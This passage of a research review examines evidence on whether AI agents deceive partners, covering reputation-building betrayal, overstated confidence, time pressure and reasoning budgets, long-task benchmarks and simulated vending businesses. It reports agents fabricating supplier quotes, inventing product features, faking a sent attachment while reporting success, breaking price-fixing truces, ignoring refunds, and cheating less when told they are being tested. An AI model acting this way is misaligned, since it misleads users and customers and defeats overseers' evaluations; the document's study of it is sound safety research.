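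The 75% figure comes from only 12 games, and it would have been 50% if three of them had gone the other way. The games may also not have been independent, because the agents remembered earlier ones and could have learned the tactic from each other. Even at the same level of effort, the rate varied from none of six to 36%.

An evil player may also let an early mission succeed just to avoid exposure, rather than to build trust. The first mission has only two team members, so sabotage would immediately put both under suspicion.

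The rules of Avalon reward deceit. An evil player that admits its role will probably lose, and every player knows that two of the five are meant to deceive. The experiment shows that GPT-5.1 can delay a betrayal when its role calls for one, but not that it would do so when selling laptops.

### How a good reputation extends the reach of a lie

A trusted seller can mislead more people than an unknown one. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a simulated marketplace where AI merchants write their own product listings. A higher rating brings a merchant more buyers, so the same false claim does more harm. Buyers also scrutinise a trusted merchant less. Under the paper's settings, a misled buyer is about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with the lowest rating as about one with the highest.

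That ratio is an assumption of the simulation, not a measurement of how buyers behave. If it is roughly right, a penalty based only on the number of complaints will be too light for the merchants that can do the most damage. Yang and colleagues therefore propose a penalty that grows with the merchant's rating and excludes the low level of complaints that honest merchants also receive.

A good record can also protect an agent after something goes wrong. Schmidt gives the example of a creditor whose payment hasn't arrived. The debtor may have decided not to pay or simply forgotten, or the cheque may have been lost in the post. In Schmidt's model, a debtor with a good history may get extra time, while one with a bad history may not. Giving extra time is sensible when most failures are accidents, but it may let a trusted agent betray its partner more than once.

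Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, found that the same ambiguity prevents full honesty from being an equilibrium when a user delegates work to an agent. The user can do a task herself or pay the agent to try it. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. If the user were sure that the agent's reports were honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate its confidence without damaging its reputation for honesty.

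When a language model played the agent, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The researchers calculate that such reporting destroys 68% of what the two sides could gain from delegation. Most of that loss would remain even if the user understood the agent's strategy, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

But the model did not exploit trust as fully as it could have. It sometimes failed to report high confidence in situations where doing so was always the best strategy. The researchers infer that it underestimated how secure its reputation was. A model that judged this more accurately might exaggerate more.

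Sellers may also have less reason to protect their reputation when they plan to leave a market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. Some of those sellers may have been exploiting their good reputation, but others may have left because their business was already failing.

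A deceptive seller may not need to earn trust if it can get a new identity. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve seller identities, some of them controlled by a single agent built to deceive. Whenever a deceptive identity's rating fell below 0.3, the agent replaced that identity with a new one that started at 0.8. The deceptive identities took less than 5% of sales revenue when there were three of them, and 10% to 17% when there were nine. Buyers avoided most of the fraud, but partly by buying less, so honest sellers could lose business too.

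A reputation system can also change how agents lie without making them more honest. In a laboratory experiment with people, Villeval and coauthors found that participants concerned about their reputation replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. The recognisable GPT-5.1 repair experts may have done something similar. Such an agent can keep a clean record while deceiving its partners throughout.

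### When deceit is not part of the game

None of these studies clearly shows an AI agent whose role didn't call for deceit behaving honestly in order to betray a partner later. They do show agents lying without being told to, but those agents usually didn't try to earn trust first.

The sellers in Lei and colleagues' market came fairly close to earning trust in order to betray it. They ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and chose both the quality of their products and what to advertise. When only buyers' ratings restrained them, they exploited weaknesses in the rating system. They deceived less when they could attach a warrant, a deposit that a seller loses if a buyer proves the claim false. Because the seller loses the deposit over a lie about that particular sale, a warrant can deter even a seller with no future business to lose. But the sellers' exploitation of the rating system doesn't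 show that they had been honest earlier in order to exploit it.

Yang and colleagues' merchants seem to have been even less patient. Under competitive pressure, they made up product features in 63% to 80% of listings, despite instructions to be honest. They cut back sharply after lying had cost them sales and a short note had prompted them to reconsider. Telling them the reputation rule in advance did not have the same effect. An agent planning a later betrayal would protect its rating before losing any sales.

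Evidence from repeated games also mostly suggests that agents don't build trust in order to betray it. In *When Agents Lie*, broken promises were usually most common in the first round, whereas an agent building trust would keep its early promises. Models competing in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated vending business, have formed price cartels without being told to, but a cartel doesn't require winning a victim's trust first.

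This is weak evidence that agents wouldn't betray trust in this way, because many of these experiments gave them little reason to wait. In the repair market, for instance, an expert could cheat immediately and still keep its customers. An agent benefits from earning trust before cheating only when partners withhold business from agents they don't trust. If AI buyers become more careful, sellers that now lie from the start may do better by being honest for a while.

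A test could adapt Ettinger and Jehiel's design. Researchers could tell some agents at the start that a particular later round will have much higher stakes, and give others the same number of equally important rounds. Partners would have to respond to lies, and researchers would not assign the agents a deceptive role or require them to lie. An agent saving its credibility should be more honest than the comparison group before the important round and less honest during it. The game should continue after that round, since people almost stopped using the tactic when the important round was the last.

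## Does time pressure make people and AI agents more or less honest?

The time an agent has to decide is separate from the number of rounds it will play. Extra rounds change how much a lie can hurt a seller later, while extra time affects how carefully the seller can weigh those consequences and whether it can come up with a convincing lie.

Psychologists have two opposing ideas about how time pressure affects people's honesty, and experiments have supported both. One is that lying for profit is an impulse people have to restrain, so hurried people would lie more. The other is that the truth comes to mind first and a lie takes effort to construct, so they would lie less.

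### Hurried reports of a die roll

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, had students roll a die under a cup with a small hole in the top, so only they could see the result. The students could earn 10 shekels, about $2.50, for each point they reported. Honest reports would average about 3.5. In the first experiment, students rolled three times, but only the first roll counted. Those with no time limit reported 3.87 on average, and those with 20 seconds reported 4.56. In the second experiment, other students rolled once. They averaged 3.42 with no time limit, which shows no sign of lying, and 4.38 with an eight-second limit.

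Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to take the money, and that time lets them restrain that impulse unless they have an excuse. Seeing a six on a roll that doesn't count may be such an excuse, because reporting it feels less like inventing a number. That would explain why students with unlimited time lied somewhat in the first experiment but not in the second. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the hurried students' reports, since 25 of 26 additional students remembered their roll correctly under the same time limits.

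But each experiment had only 72 usable reports. With about 36 people in each group, the average die rolls would differ by at least 0.4 about a third of the time even if nobody lied. In *Does Honesty Require Time?*, Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues (2020) registered their plans, then repeated the second experiment twice with more people. Time pressure did not increase cheating among 428 participants, or among another 297 tested in small groups, as in the original. In the larger replication, the data were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one. In the smaller replication, they were about 10 times as likely.

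### When a lie takes money from someone else

In *Does the truth come naturally?*, Capraro (2017) found the opposite effect, that time pressure made participants more honest. Participants had to report which of two groups they belonged to. The truth earned them and another participant 10 cents each, while a lie earned them 20 cents and the other participant 9. Some had to answer within five seconds, and others had to wait at least 30 seconds before answering.

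This design had two flaws. Lying increased the two people's total payment, so a participant might have lied partly to raise that total. The screen also always displayed the participant's own group number, and a hurried person might simply type whatever number is on the screen. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018) corrected both flaws in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, a study of 1,389 participants. A lie now moved 5 cents from the other person to the liar, and half the participants saw the other person's group number instead of their own.

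| Number on the screen | Honest under time pressure | Honest after a forced wait |
|---|---|---|
| Own group | 65.5% | 56.8% |
| Other person's group | 72.5% | 69.7% |

Time pressure didn't make people less honest when the screen showed the other person's group, as it would have if hurried people had just copied the number. But the 3-point difference in that row could easily be chance, so the evidence for intuitive honesty comes mostly from the version with the original flaw.

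Only 8.4% of the hurried participants answered within five seconds, and the hurried group took over ten seconds on average. There was also no group that could answer whenever it liked, so making people wait 30 seconds may have made them less honest, rather than haste making anyone more honest.

Researchers can't easily avoid the problem of late answers. Shalvi and colleagues dropped the six people who missed the time limit, which can bias the sample if slow people differ from fast ones. Capraro and colleagues kept everyone, which weakens the time pressure. Capraro (2019) also points out in *The dual-process approach to human sociality* that participants can read the instructions for as long as they like, so they may decide what to do before the clock starts.

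### Time to notice and prepare a lie

Preparation could explain some of the conflict. In the die experiments, students knew before the clock started that higher numbers paid more. Capraro's review describes a 2013 experiment by Foerster and colleagues that gave participants less chance to prepare. They reported a series of rolls, either immediately or after a delay, and were more honest when they reported immediately. *Honesty requires time*, a reply defending the original result, argues that the designs differ too much to compare, since Foerster's participants made many reports and each experienced both conditions.

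In 2018, Lohse, Simon and Konrad gave people an opportunity to lie without telling them about it in advance. Time pressure increased honesty, which the researchers attributed to hurried people not noticing that they could lie. A seller surprised by a question about a battery might tell the truth for the same reason. By the tenth order, the seller would know what customers ask and could have a false answer ready, so time pressure might no longer matter. Nobody in these experiments dealt with the same partner repeatedly, so this is a guess about how time pressure and repeated rounds might interact.

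More time doesn't reliably help people come up with lies, either. Gunia and colleagues found that giving senders three minutes to think made them more honest in a sender–receiver game, and Andersen and colleagues found that a day to reflect had no effect in a task similar to the die roll.

### Does it matter who loses?

In the die experiments, lying took money only from the researchers' budget, whereas in Capraro's it took money from another participant. Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues (2019) pooled 73 experiments with 12,711 people in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* to test whether this difference explains the conflicting results. Pushing people to rely on intuition raised the odds of lying by 46% when the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, but had no clear effect when the victim was another person. The team suggested that an impulse to avoid hurting others cancels out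 the impulse to take the money.

This evidence is weaker than the number of experiments makes it look. Only 16 of them had a concrete victim, and the difference between concrete and abstract victims narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 14 used time pressure. Many of the others tired people out first, a method whose effects later researchers have struggled to reproduce. Small studies also seem to have inflated the result. In a second analysis, of how much people lied, the 14 most precise studies with an abstract victim showed no average effect. An effect appeared only as Köbis and colleagues added the 31 less precise ones.

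Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, varied the victim and the time limit in the same experiment. They had 764 people in China roll three virtual dice on their phones and report the number on the first, which determined their payment of up to 6 yuan. Some believed they were sharing a 7-yuan pot with another participant, who would lose whatever they gained. The table shows how many cheated.

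| Who loses | 13-second limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 31% | 29% |
| Nobody in particular | 23% | 20% |

Time pressure made no clear difference with either kind of victim, but the pressure was mild. People with a time limit took 10 seconds on average, and people without one took 14. For an abstract victim, the margin of error also runs from a 28% fall in the odds of cheating to a 90% rise, so the effect could still be as large as the one Köbis and colleagues estimated. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people cheated more when the victim was another participant, perhaps because sharing a pot felt like a contest.

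In a newer meta-analysis that includes truth-telling, Capraro concludes that intuition leads people to avoid harming others, especially if they might be harmed themselves (*The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, 2024). That fits the idea that a concrete victim matters. It could also mean that hurried people are honest mainly when lying would do more harm.

Time pressure probably has little effect on how often people lie, at least at the mild levels used in these experiments. The experiments also provide less evidence about partners than the word "victim" implies, because in both Capraro's and Cheng's designs the other person lost money but never had to decide whether to believe a report.

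### Three kinds of time pressure for an AI agent

A deadline makes a person both think for less time and feel rushed. Researchers can vary these two effects separately when testing an AI agent, and "time pressure" could mean any of three changes to a test.

For a language model, the closest match to having little time to think is a small deliberation budget, which limits how much reasoning it can write out before it answers. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each small piece of text it produces, so writing less reasoning gives it less computation to work out its answer.

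A deadline stated in the prompt doesn't reduce the computation available to an agent. A seller agent that reads "the customer needs an answer in ten seconds" can't tell how much time has passed unless its software supplies a clock. The sentence can still affect the agent's honesty, for example by leading it to write less reasoning or by suggesting that an unchecked answer is acceptable. In this way, a stated deadline resembles other situational pressure, such as the events of varying pressure in *LH-Deception*. A researcher could add the deadline while keeping the length of the reasoning fixed to test whether the wording alone affects honesty.

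A cap on turns limits what the agent can do. A seller with one turn left can't run the battery diagnostic and then report the result, so it can either admit that it hasn't tested the battery or make up a result. A cap therefore creates a reason to fabricate that a small deliberation budget doesn't. If the agent knows about the cap, it knows when the interaction will end, which can also weaken its reasons for honesty. The cap may have no effect if it is generous, as in *AgentDecept*, where the average run ended well before reaching it.

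An agent that lies more when it has few turns may still be honest when it has little time to think but plenty of turns to check the facts.

### Longer reasoning and more honest recommendations

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) varied how much a model could deliberate in dilemmas where being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises an employee for an analysis that a teammate produced. Correcting the manager means losing a raise, which the researchers varied from $1,000 to $100,000. The model chooses between giving the teammate credit and accepting the praise.

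The researchers measured what a model would choose without reasoning by reading the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" immediately after the dilemma. In the other conditions, they told it to write 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences before choosing, or to reason without a set length. They used six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, the largest with 30 billion parameters.

Without reasoning, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made them more likely to choose the honest option, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Yuan and colleagues say that people, by contrast, become less honest when they have time to deliberate. But they base this claim on Capraro's two experiments, and results from studies of people conflict, which makes the contrast much less certain.

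The effect of longer reasoning may not carry over to more capable models. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but raising its reasoning setting from low to medium or high made almost no difference.

Part of the effect comes from the instruction to deliberate rather than from the extra thinking. When the researchers checked which answer a model would give at each point in its reasoning, they found that the instruction often switched its answer to the honest one before it had written a sentence. The models in Zheng and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas similarly responded to wording alone. An experiment on deliberation budgets therefore needs a condition in which the model reads the same instruction but has to answer immediately.

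### Why a deceptive answer might be less stable

Reasoning may help a model find good arguments for honesty, but Yuan and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the written reasoning often didn't reveal what the model would decide. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the reasoning of the largest Gemma model, cut off just before the decision, and asked it to predict the choice. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when Gemma went on to recommend honesty, but only 53% of the time when Gemma recommended deception, which is about chance. Many of the texts listed the pros and cons of both options without arguing for either.

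They propose instead that deceptive answers are less stable. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space. In their account, the positions that lead to honest answers form a large, connected region, while those that lead to deceptive answers form smaller or more scattered regions. Each sentence of reasoning moves the model to a new position, which is likely to take it out of a deceptive region but not out of the honest one.

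The researchers reworded the dilemmas, had the models write new reasoning for the same dilemma, and added random noise to the models' internal states. Each of these disturbances changed deceptive answers to honest ones much more often than the reverse, which fits this account.

However, some of that imbalance would occur with any uncommon answer. Suppose a model always chooses honesty in seven dilemmas out of ten and is equally likely to choose either option in the other three. If it answers each dilemma twice, half of its initially deceptive answers will change, but only about 9% of its initially honest ones will. Deception would look fragile because the model chooses it only in borderline cases.

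This alternative can't explain why reasoning makes honesty more common overall, since answering again at random would leave the average unchanged. Yuan and colleagues also found more direct evidence when they compared equal numbers of cases where reasoning switched an answer towards honesty and towards deception. The models' reasoning stayed on the deceptive side for shorter stretches.

They also blended pairs of internal states that had led to the same answer. In a mid-sized Gemma model, every path between two honest states stayed honest, but about 16% of the paths between two deceptive states passed through a point where the model no longer favoured the deceptive option. In a small Qwen model, no path of either kind changed the answer until the researchers added noise, and then the difference between the two kinds was small. The shape of the deceptive regions therefore seems to vary between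 models. The dilemmas in which reasoning helps also overlapped little from one model to another.

### From a dilemma to a partner

The models in these experiments recommended an answer to a single dilemma. They didn't send a false message, nobody relied on what they wrote, and any loss from being honest fell on a character in the story. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation may not match what a model would do under stress.

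The dilemmas also spell out the deceptive option, so a model can choose it without any reasoning. A seller agent, by contrast, has to notice that a lie would be useful, decide which fact to hide, and invent something that fits what the buyer already knows. With little time to reason, it might stay honest because it doesn't complete these steps, like the people in the experiment by Lohse and colleagues. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same opportunity to lie in two forms: a choice between two written options and a free message to a partner. If longer reasoning mainly returns a model to an honest default, honesty should rise with the reasoning budget in both forms. If it also helps the model construct lies, honesty should rise less, or fall, when the agent writes a free message.

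Ellawela's small comparison of reasoning effort in Avalon suggests that reasoning can also help an agent decide when to lie in a game. Evil players had no honest option that longer reasoning could lead them to, so this result doesn't contradict those from the dilemmas. Reasoning about what is right could make a model more honest even if reasoning about how to win could make the same model better at deceiving.

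The effect of more reasoning on a strategic agent's honesty should then depend on how long it expects the interaction to last. A seller that doesn't think ahead may see only the immediate gain from a lie, while one that does will be honest if it expects many more orders and may lie if it expects only a few. An experiment that allows very little reasoning could therefore find that a longer interaction makes no difference to an agent's honesty, even though it would if the agent had time to think.

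## Do long tasks bring out deception that short tests miss?

Short tests rarely give an agent a mistake of its own to cover up, unless their designers include one. Several research teams have given agents long tasks and found a good deal of deception. But long tasks also tend to put more pressure on agents, offer them more opportunities to deceive and set them different goals, so length itself may not be the cause.

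### Fourteen tasks for one supervisor

In *LH-Deception*, Xu and colleagues had each agent work as a consultant for a fictional software start-up. The 14 tasks run from market research to a launch plan, and each builds on earlier results. Each task has a 50% chance of an event that makes honesty inconvenient, such as missing data, a rival's low bid or a chief executive who wants the agent to exaggerate.

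GPT-5-mini acts as the supervisor. After each attempt, it gives feedback and updates three scores between −1 and 1, for trust in the agent, satisfaction with the work and comfort with the collaboration. After the run, GPT-5 acts as auditor and judges each round using the full record.

Eleven models completed 20 runs each. The auditor flagged deception in 21% of rounds by Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest rate, and 79% by DeepSeek V3-0324, the highest. Most of the deception was fabrication rather than concealment or evasion. The models date from November 2024 to August 2025, so these rates don't describe current models.

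One of the auditor's rules may have raised the rates. The agents could use only the start-up's own files, and the auditor counted outside information as falsification if the agent didn't label it. An agent that quoted a familiar market figure from its training could break this rule without meaning to mislead anyone. The auditor's instructions also required a plausible intent to mislead, but the auditor had to infer that intent from the text.

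### More pressure, same number of tasks

To measure the effect of pressure, Xu and colleagues gave two models the same events at four levels of severity. In the mildest version of one event, a sales team would like to emphasise strong returns and the compliance team suggests adding notes on method. In the most severe version, the start-up will lose a $2 million pilot project unless the two teams settle their dispute. The table shows the percentage of rounds the auditor flagged.

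| Model | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 | 36 | 38 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 58 | 65 | 51 |

DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate more than doubled, and the increase is nearly three times its standard error. The number of tasks stayed the same, so a longer assignment can't explain the increase.

GPT-4o's deception fell by 14 points at the critical level. Xu and colleagues read its transcripts and found that it often answered the most severe events with statements about being honest and reliable. This may explain the drop, but the drop is smaller than its standard error of about 17 points, and the earlier 19-point rise is no larger than its standard error. GPT-4o's results are therefore compatible with pressure having no effect, and the evidence that pressure increases deception comes mainly from DeepSeek V3.1.

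The researchers didn't run a version without events. They argue that it would still contain temptation, because an agent trying to satisfy its supervisor has a reason to hide errors. That seems right, but running it would have shown how much deception the tasks produce on their own.

### Did the supervisor notice?

Across the 11 models, those that deceived more also earned less trust, with a correlation of about −0.80. Xu and colleagues conclude that deception erodes trust, but some of the correlation is built into the experiment because the supervisor is instructed to lower its trust when it notices deception.

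The supervisor may also have been reacting largely to poor work. Across the models, average trust and average satisfaction have a correlation of 0.99. The auditor found deception in 76% of rounds by gpt-oss-120b, but the supervisor was fairly satisfied with its work and gave it an average trust score of −0.18. The auditor found deception in fewer of GPT-4o's rounds (64%), but the supervisor was less satisfied with its work and trusted it less (−0.75). A partner that judges honesty by the quality of the work could therefore keep trusting a deceptive agent for a long time if the agent works well.

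### What an auditor sees in the whole record

Xu and colleagues also tested whether an auditor needs the whole record to recognise deception. One auditor judged only the step after each event, while the other could read the full history. The table shows the percentage of cases each flagged.

| Model | Single step | Whole record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 31.1 | 33.5 |
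| GPT-4o | 51.1 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 70.5 | 79.3 |

The researchers report that auditing the whole record found 7.1% more deception. That figure is the average gap in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 16%. They also write that up to 12.6% of the additional cases were subtle omissions or delayed misrepresentations. That figure probably isn't a share of the additional cases, because 12.6 percentage points is the entire gap for GPT-4o.

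The comparison suggests that a short extract can hide deception that took place in a long run. A number in one report may look reasonable until the auditor compares it with a number in an earlier report. But both auditors judged the same long runs, so the result can't show that agents deceive more when a task is long.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. The whole-record rates are identical to those in the main results, which cover every round, while the other auditor judged only the steps that followed an event. An auditor with more text to search may also find more false contradictions. People would have to check the additional cases separately to know how many were real.

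### Does length explain the gap with short tests?

The main argument that short tests miss deception comes from comparing benchmarks. GPT-4o deceived 29.3% of the time on DeceptionBench (Huang et al., 2025) and 63.7% of the time in *LH-Deception*. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model can pass a short test and still fail badly in a long interaction.

The two benchmarks use different tasks, pressures and judges, any of which could produce such a gap. Part of DeceptionBench is also interactive, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so it isn't purely a short test.

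A second comparison is even less informative. The model o4-mini failed 5.0% of the time on SnitchBench and deceived 31.3% of the time in the consulting tasks. SnitchBench tests whether models report suspicious behavior to the authorities, so failing it doesn't involve lying to a partner.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how much the choice of tasks matters. They replaced the consulting work with 14 tasks for planning a student hackathon, and the auditor flagged far more rounds.

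| Model | Consulting | Hackathon planning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 31% | 56% |
| o3 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 89% |

Changing the subject matter raised the rates by 21 to 25 percentage points without adding any tasks. GPT-4o's gap between DeceptionBench and the consulting tasks is 34 points, so a difference in subject matter alone could account for much of it.

In the consulting tasks, models that needed more rounds also deceived more, with a correlation of 0.72. The agents' weakness could explain this, but deception may also have lengthened the runs. The supervisor is instructed to reject work in which it finds serious deception and ask for a correction, which adds another round.

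The case studies better illustrate what length could contribute. In the main example of a "chain of deception", Qwen3-235B cited files without disclosing that they came from earlier tasks, and the supervisor praised the work. In the next round, the agent reported that 33% of lost customers had left over missing software connections, a figure that was not in its files. The first lapse may have led to the second. But between the two, the start-up's board had demanded proof that the product was ready for large companies, and that pressure alone could explain the invented number.

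In the other main example, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the round whenever it cited an older file. The agent replied that it had "internalized" the requirements but kept making the same mistake. A single-turn test can't produce a false claim about having learned from feedback, because the agent gets none. Still, the agent may simply have been bad at following the rule and overconfident about it.

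A controlled experiment could isolate the effect of length by using the same model, events, supervisor and auditor for a long run and a short one. One agent would work through all 14 tasks, while a fresh copy would start at task 10 with accurate results from the first nine. Researchers would then compare how honestly each agent handled task 10. A third group could start at task 10 with another agent's flawed results. If these agents reported the flaws, but agents that had made the same errors themselves concealed them, that would be evidence that agents cover up their own mistakes.

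### When something fails halfway through

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent link between longer runs and more deception in *AgentDecept*, which gives agents everyday errands of varying length in simulated apps. Three models, from the DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen families, took especially many turns when an app limited their searches, but they rarely deceived the user in those tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had shorter runs overall and the highest deception rate of the nine models, at 25%. These are averages for each model and type of pressure, so they could hide a link within particular errands.

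How an agent reported a failure often mattered. In the cabinet errand, the user also wanted the agent to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file, gave it the original filename, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

The agent reached the unreadable attachment many turns into the errand, so a test that stopped earlier would have missed the lie. But a short test that began with the attachment could have caught it. If agents deceive in long tasks mainly because something fails, testers can start with the failure and skip the earlier turns.

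Zhang and colleagues also varied when pressure arrived. They took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving a notice from an apparent authority before its first turn, and reran them with the notice delayed. When the notice arrived at turn 2, the agent deceived the user in only 12 of 23 judged runs. The researchers suggest that an early notice shapes the agent's plan, whereas a later one competes with work the agent has already done.

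The way the researchers chose the tasks could explain the drop just as well. They picked all 24 because the agent had deceived in each one during an earlier run with no delay. If the agent deceives only half the time in such tasks, another run with no delay would also produce about 12 cases of deception. Rerunning the tasks with the notice at the start as well would separate the two explanations.

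With longer delays, many agents finished before the notice reached them. When the researchers scheduled it for turn 15, only 9 of the 24 runs received it, and four of the six deceptive runs did not. The other model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, deceived less as the delay grew to two turns but more again at four. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether agents become more or less honest as a task goes on.

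### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run small businesses, has made much longer tests. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, each model operates a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

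In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed in the Arena against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six games, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

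*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes one broken agreement. The models were buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. After Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for it.

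This case shows why the number of broken truces is a poor measure of honesty. Opus 5 also departed from the agreement when it matched the price, but only after its rival had done so. A model that makes more agreements has more to break, and Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Nobody can tell which model was most likely to break an agreement without knowing how many each one made. These agreements also came at customers' expense, so an agent that refused to make them would have been fairer to customers and had no promise to break.

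### The same year, different conduct

If a long task with a profit goal were enough to produce deception, every capable model should deceive in Vending-Bench. The table shows what Andon Labs reported about seven models and each model's average balance when it ran a machine alone.

| Model | Lied to suppliers | Price-fixing | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None found | Yes | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | – |
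| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Yes | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | None reported | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | No | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | Yes | No | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | $9,235 |

Earlier Claude models had lied to suppliers and lied about refunds, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no such deception by Opus 4.8. This might partly reflect a lack of business skill, since Opus 4.8 accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 accepted and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. But GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most, so a model can do well in this test without lying.

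Opus 4.8's restraint may depend on the threat of punishment. In the reasoning that Andon Labs read, it seemed to turn down misconduct to avoid being punished rather than because it thought the misconduct was wrong. An agent like that could become less honest over a long run if it learned that nobody punishes it. In the July games, management answered reports with an automatic message that it might or might not act, and it never did. In one of those games, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty.

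Length itself could make an agent less honest, for instance by giving it time to learn that misconduct goes unpunished. Researchers could test this by comparing an agent's conduct before and after its first unanswered complaint, and by running other games in which the management does impose penalties.

### Some lies came early

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the simulated dates of several lies, including one on day 6. Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 per can of soda, and the supplier had refused its request for a discount to $1.00. Thirteen steps later, Opus 5.5 told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

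On day 200 of another run, Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had agreed with a former distributor by about 21% and presented the results as what the distributor had charged. It also said the distributor had supplied it for months, when it had been about three weeks. Grok 4.7 misquoted a wholesaler's price by ten cents on day 303.

These lies mostly didn't require a year of business. An agent needs only a current price and a new supplier to invent a cheaper quote, so a test of a few messages could offer the same opportunity. But a few of the lies in Vending-Bench did need a long history. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. A long run also gives an agent time to turn a single dishonest decision into a routine. Grok 4.7 repeatedly hid the fact that suppliers had sent it duplicate shipments, and wrote this into its notes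 as a policy.

A long run also makes lies harder to identify, because an agent condenses older messages when the record grows too large and may lose the exact prices. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was still in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule avoids counting memory errors as lies, but it also excludes some lies about events early in the year.

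### The same models in shorter tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs its own safety tests, most of which are probably much shorter than a simulated year. The short and long tests gave roughly similar results for Opus 4.8. Anthropic found it better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend), and Andon Labs also saw an improvement in its longer test.

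Short tests and long tasks gave conflicting results for Opus 5. Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models, according to TechFeed, and the Arena results followed days later. Results for Opus 5.5 are mixed. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that it did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in an automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios. In Vending-Bench, it considered joining a price cartel about thirty times and always declined, but it still lied to suppliers.

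Differences in length can't fully explain the disagreement over Opus 5, because Zhang and colleagues found that it never deceived in the multi-step errands of *AgentDecept*, while GPT-5.6 Sol did 15% of the time. In the Arena, however, Opus 5 invented supplier quotes, and Andon Labs didn't see a GPT model lie to a supplier until GPT-6 Sol in September.

The reversal may have more to do with who the partner is than with the length of the task. In *AgentDecept*, the agent reports to its user, while in Vending-Bench it bargains with suppliers and competes with rivals. Training could make a model honest with its user without making it honest in negotiations with others. Researchers could test this by having the same agent give the same fact first to its user and then to a supplier.

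The ranking of language models also changed between short and long games of So Long Sucker, in which four players need allies to survive but can win only by eventually betraying them. Winning takes planning as well as deceit, and planning is harder in a longer game. A model may therefore rank higher in longer games because it plays better, without being less honest.

Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that added one line to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed.

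In a simulated business, knowing that the situation isn't real may have the opposite effect. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. The same awareness could therefore explain why a model scores low on deception in a short audit but high in a simulated year.

### Length, pressure, opportunity or instructions?

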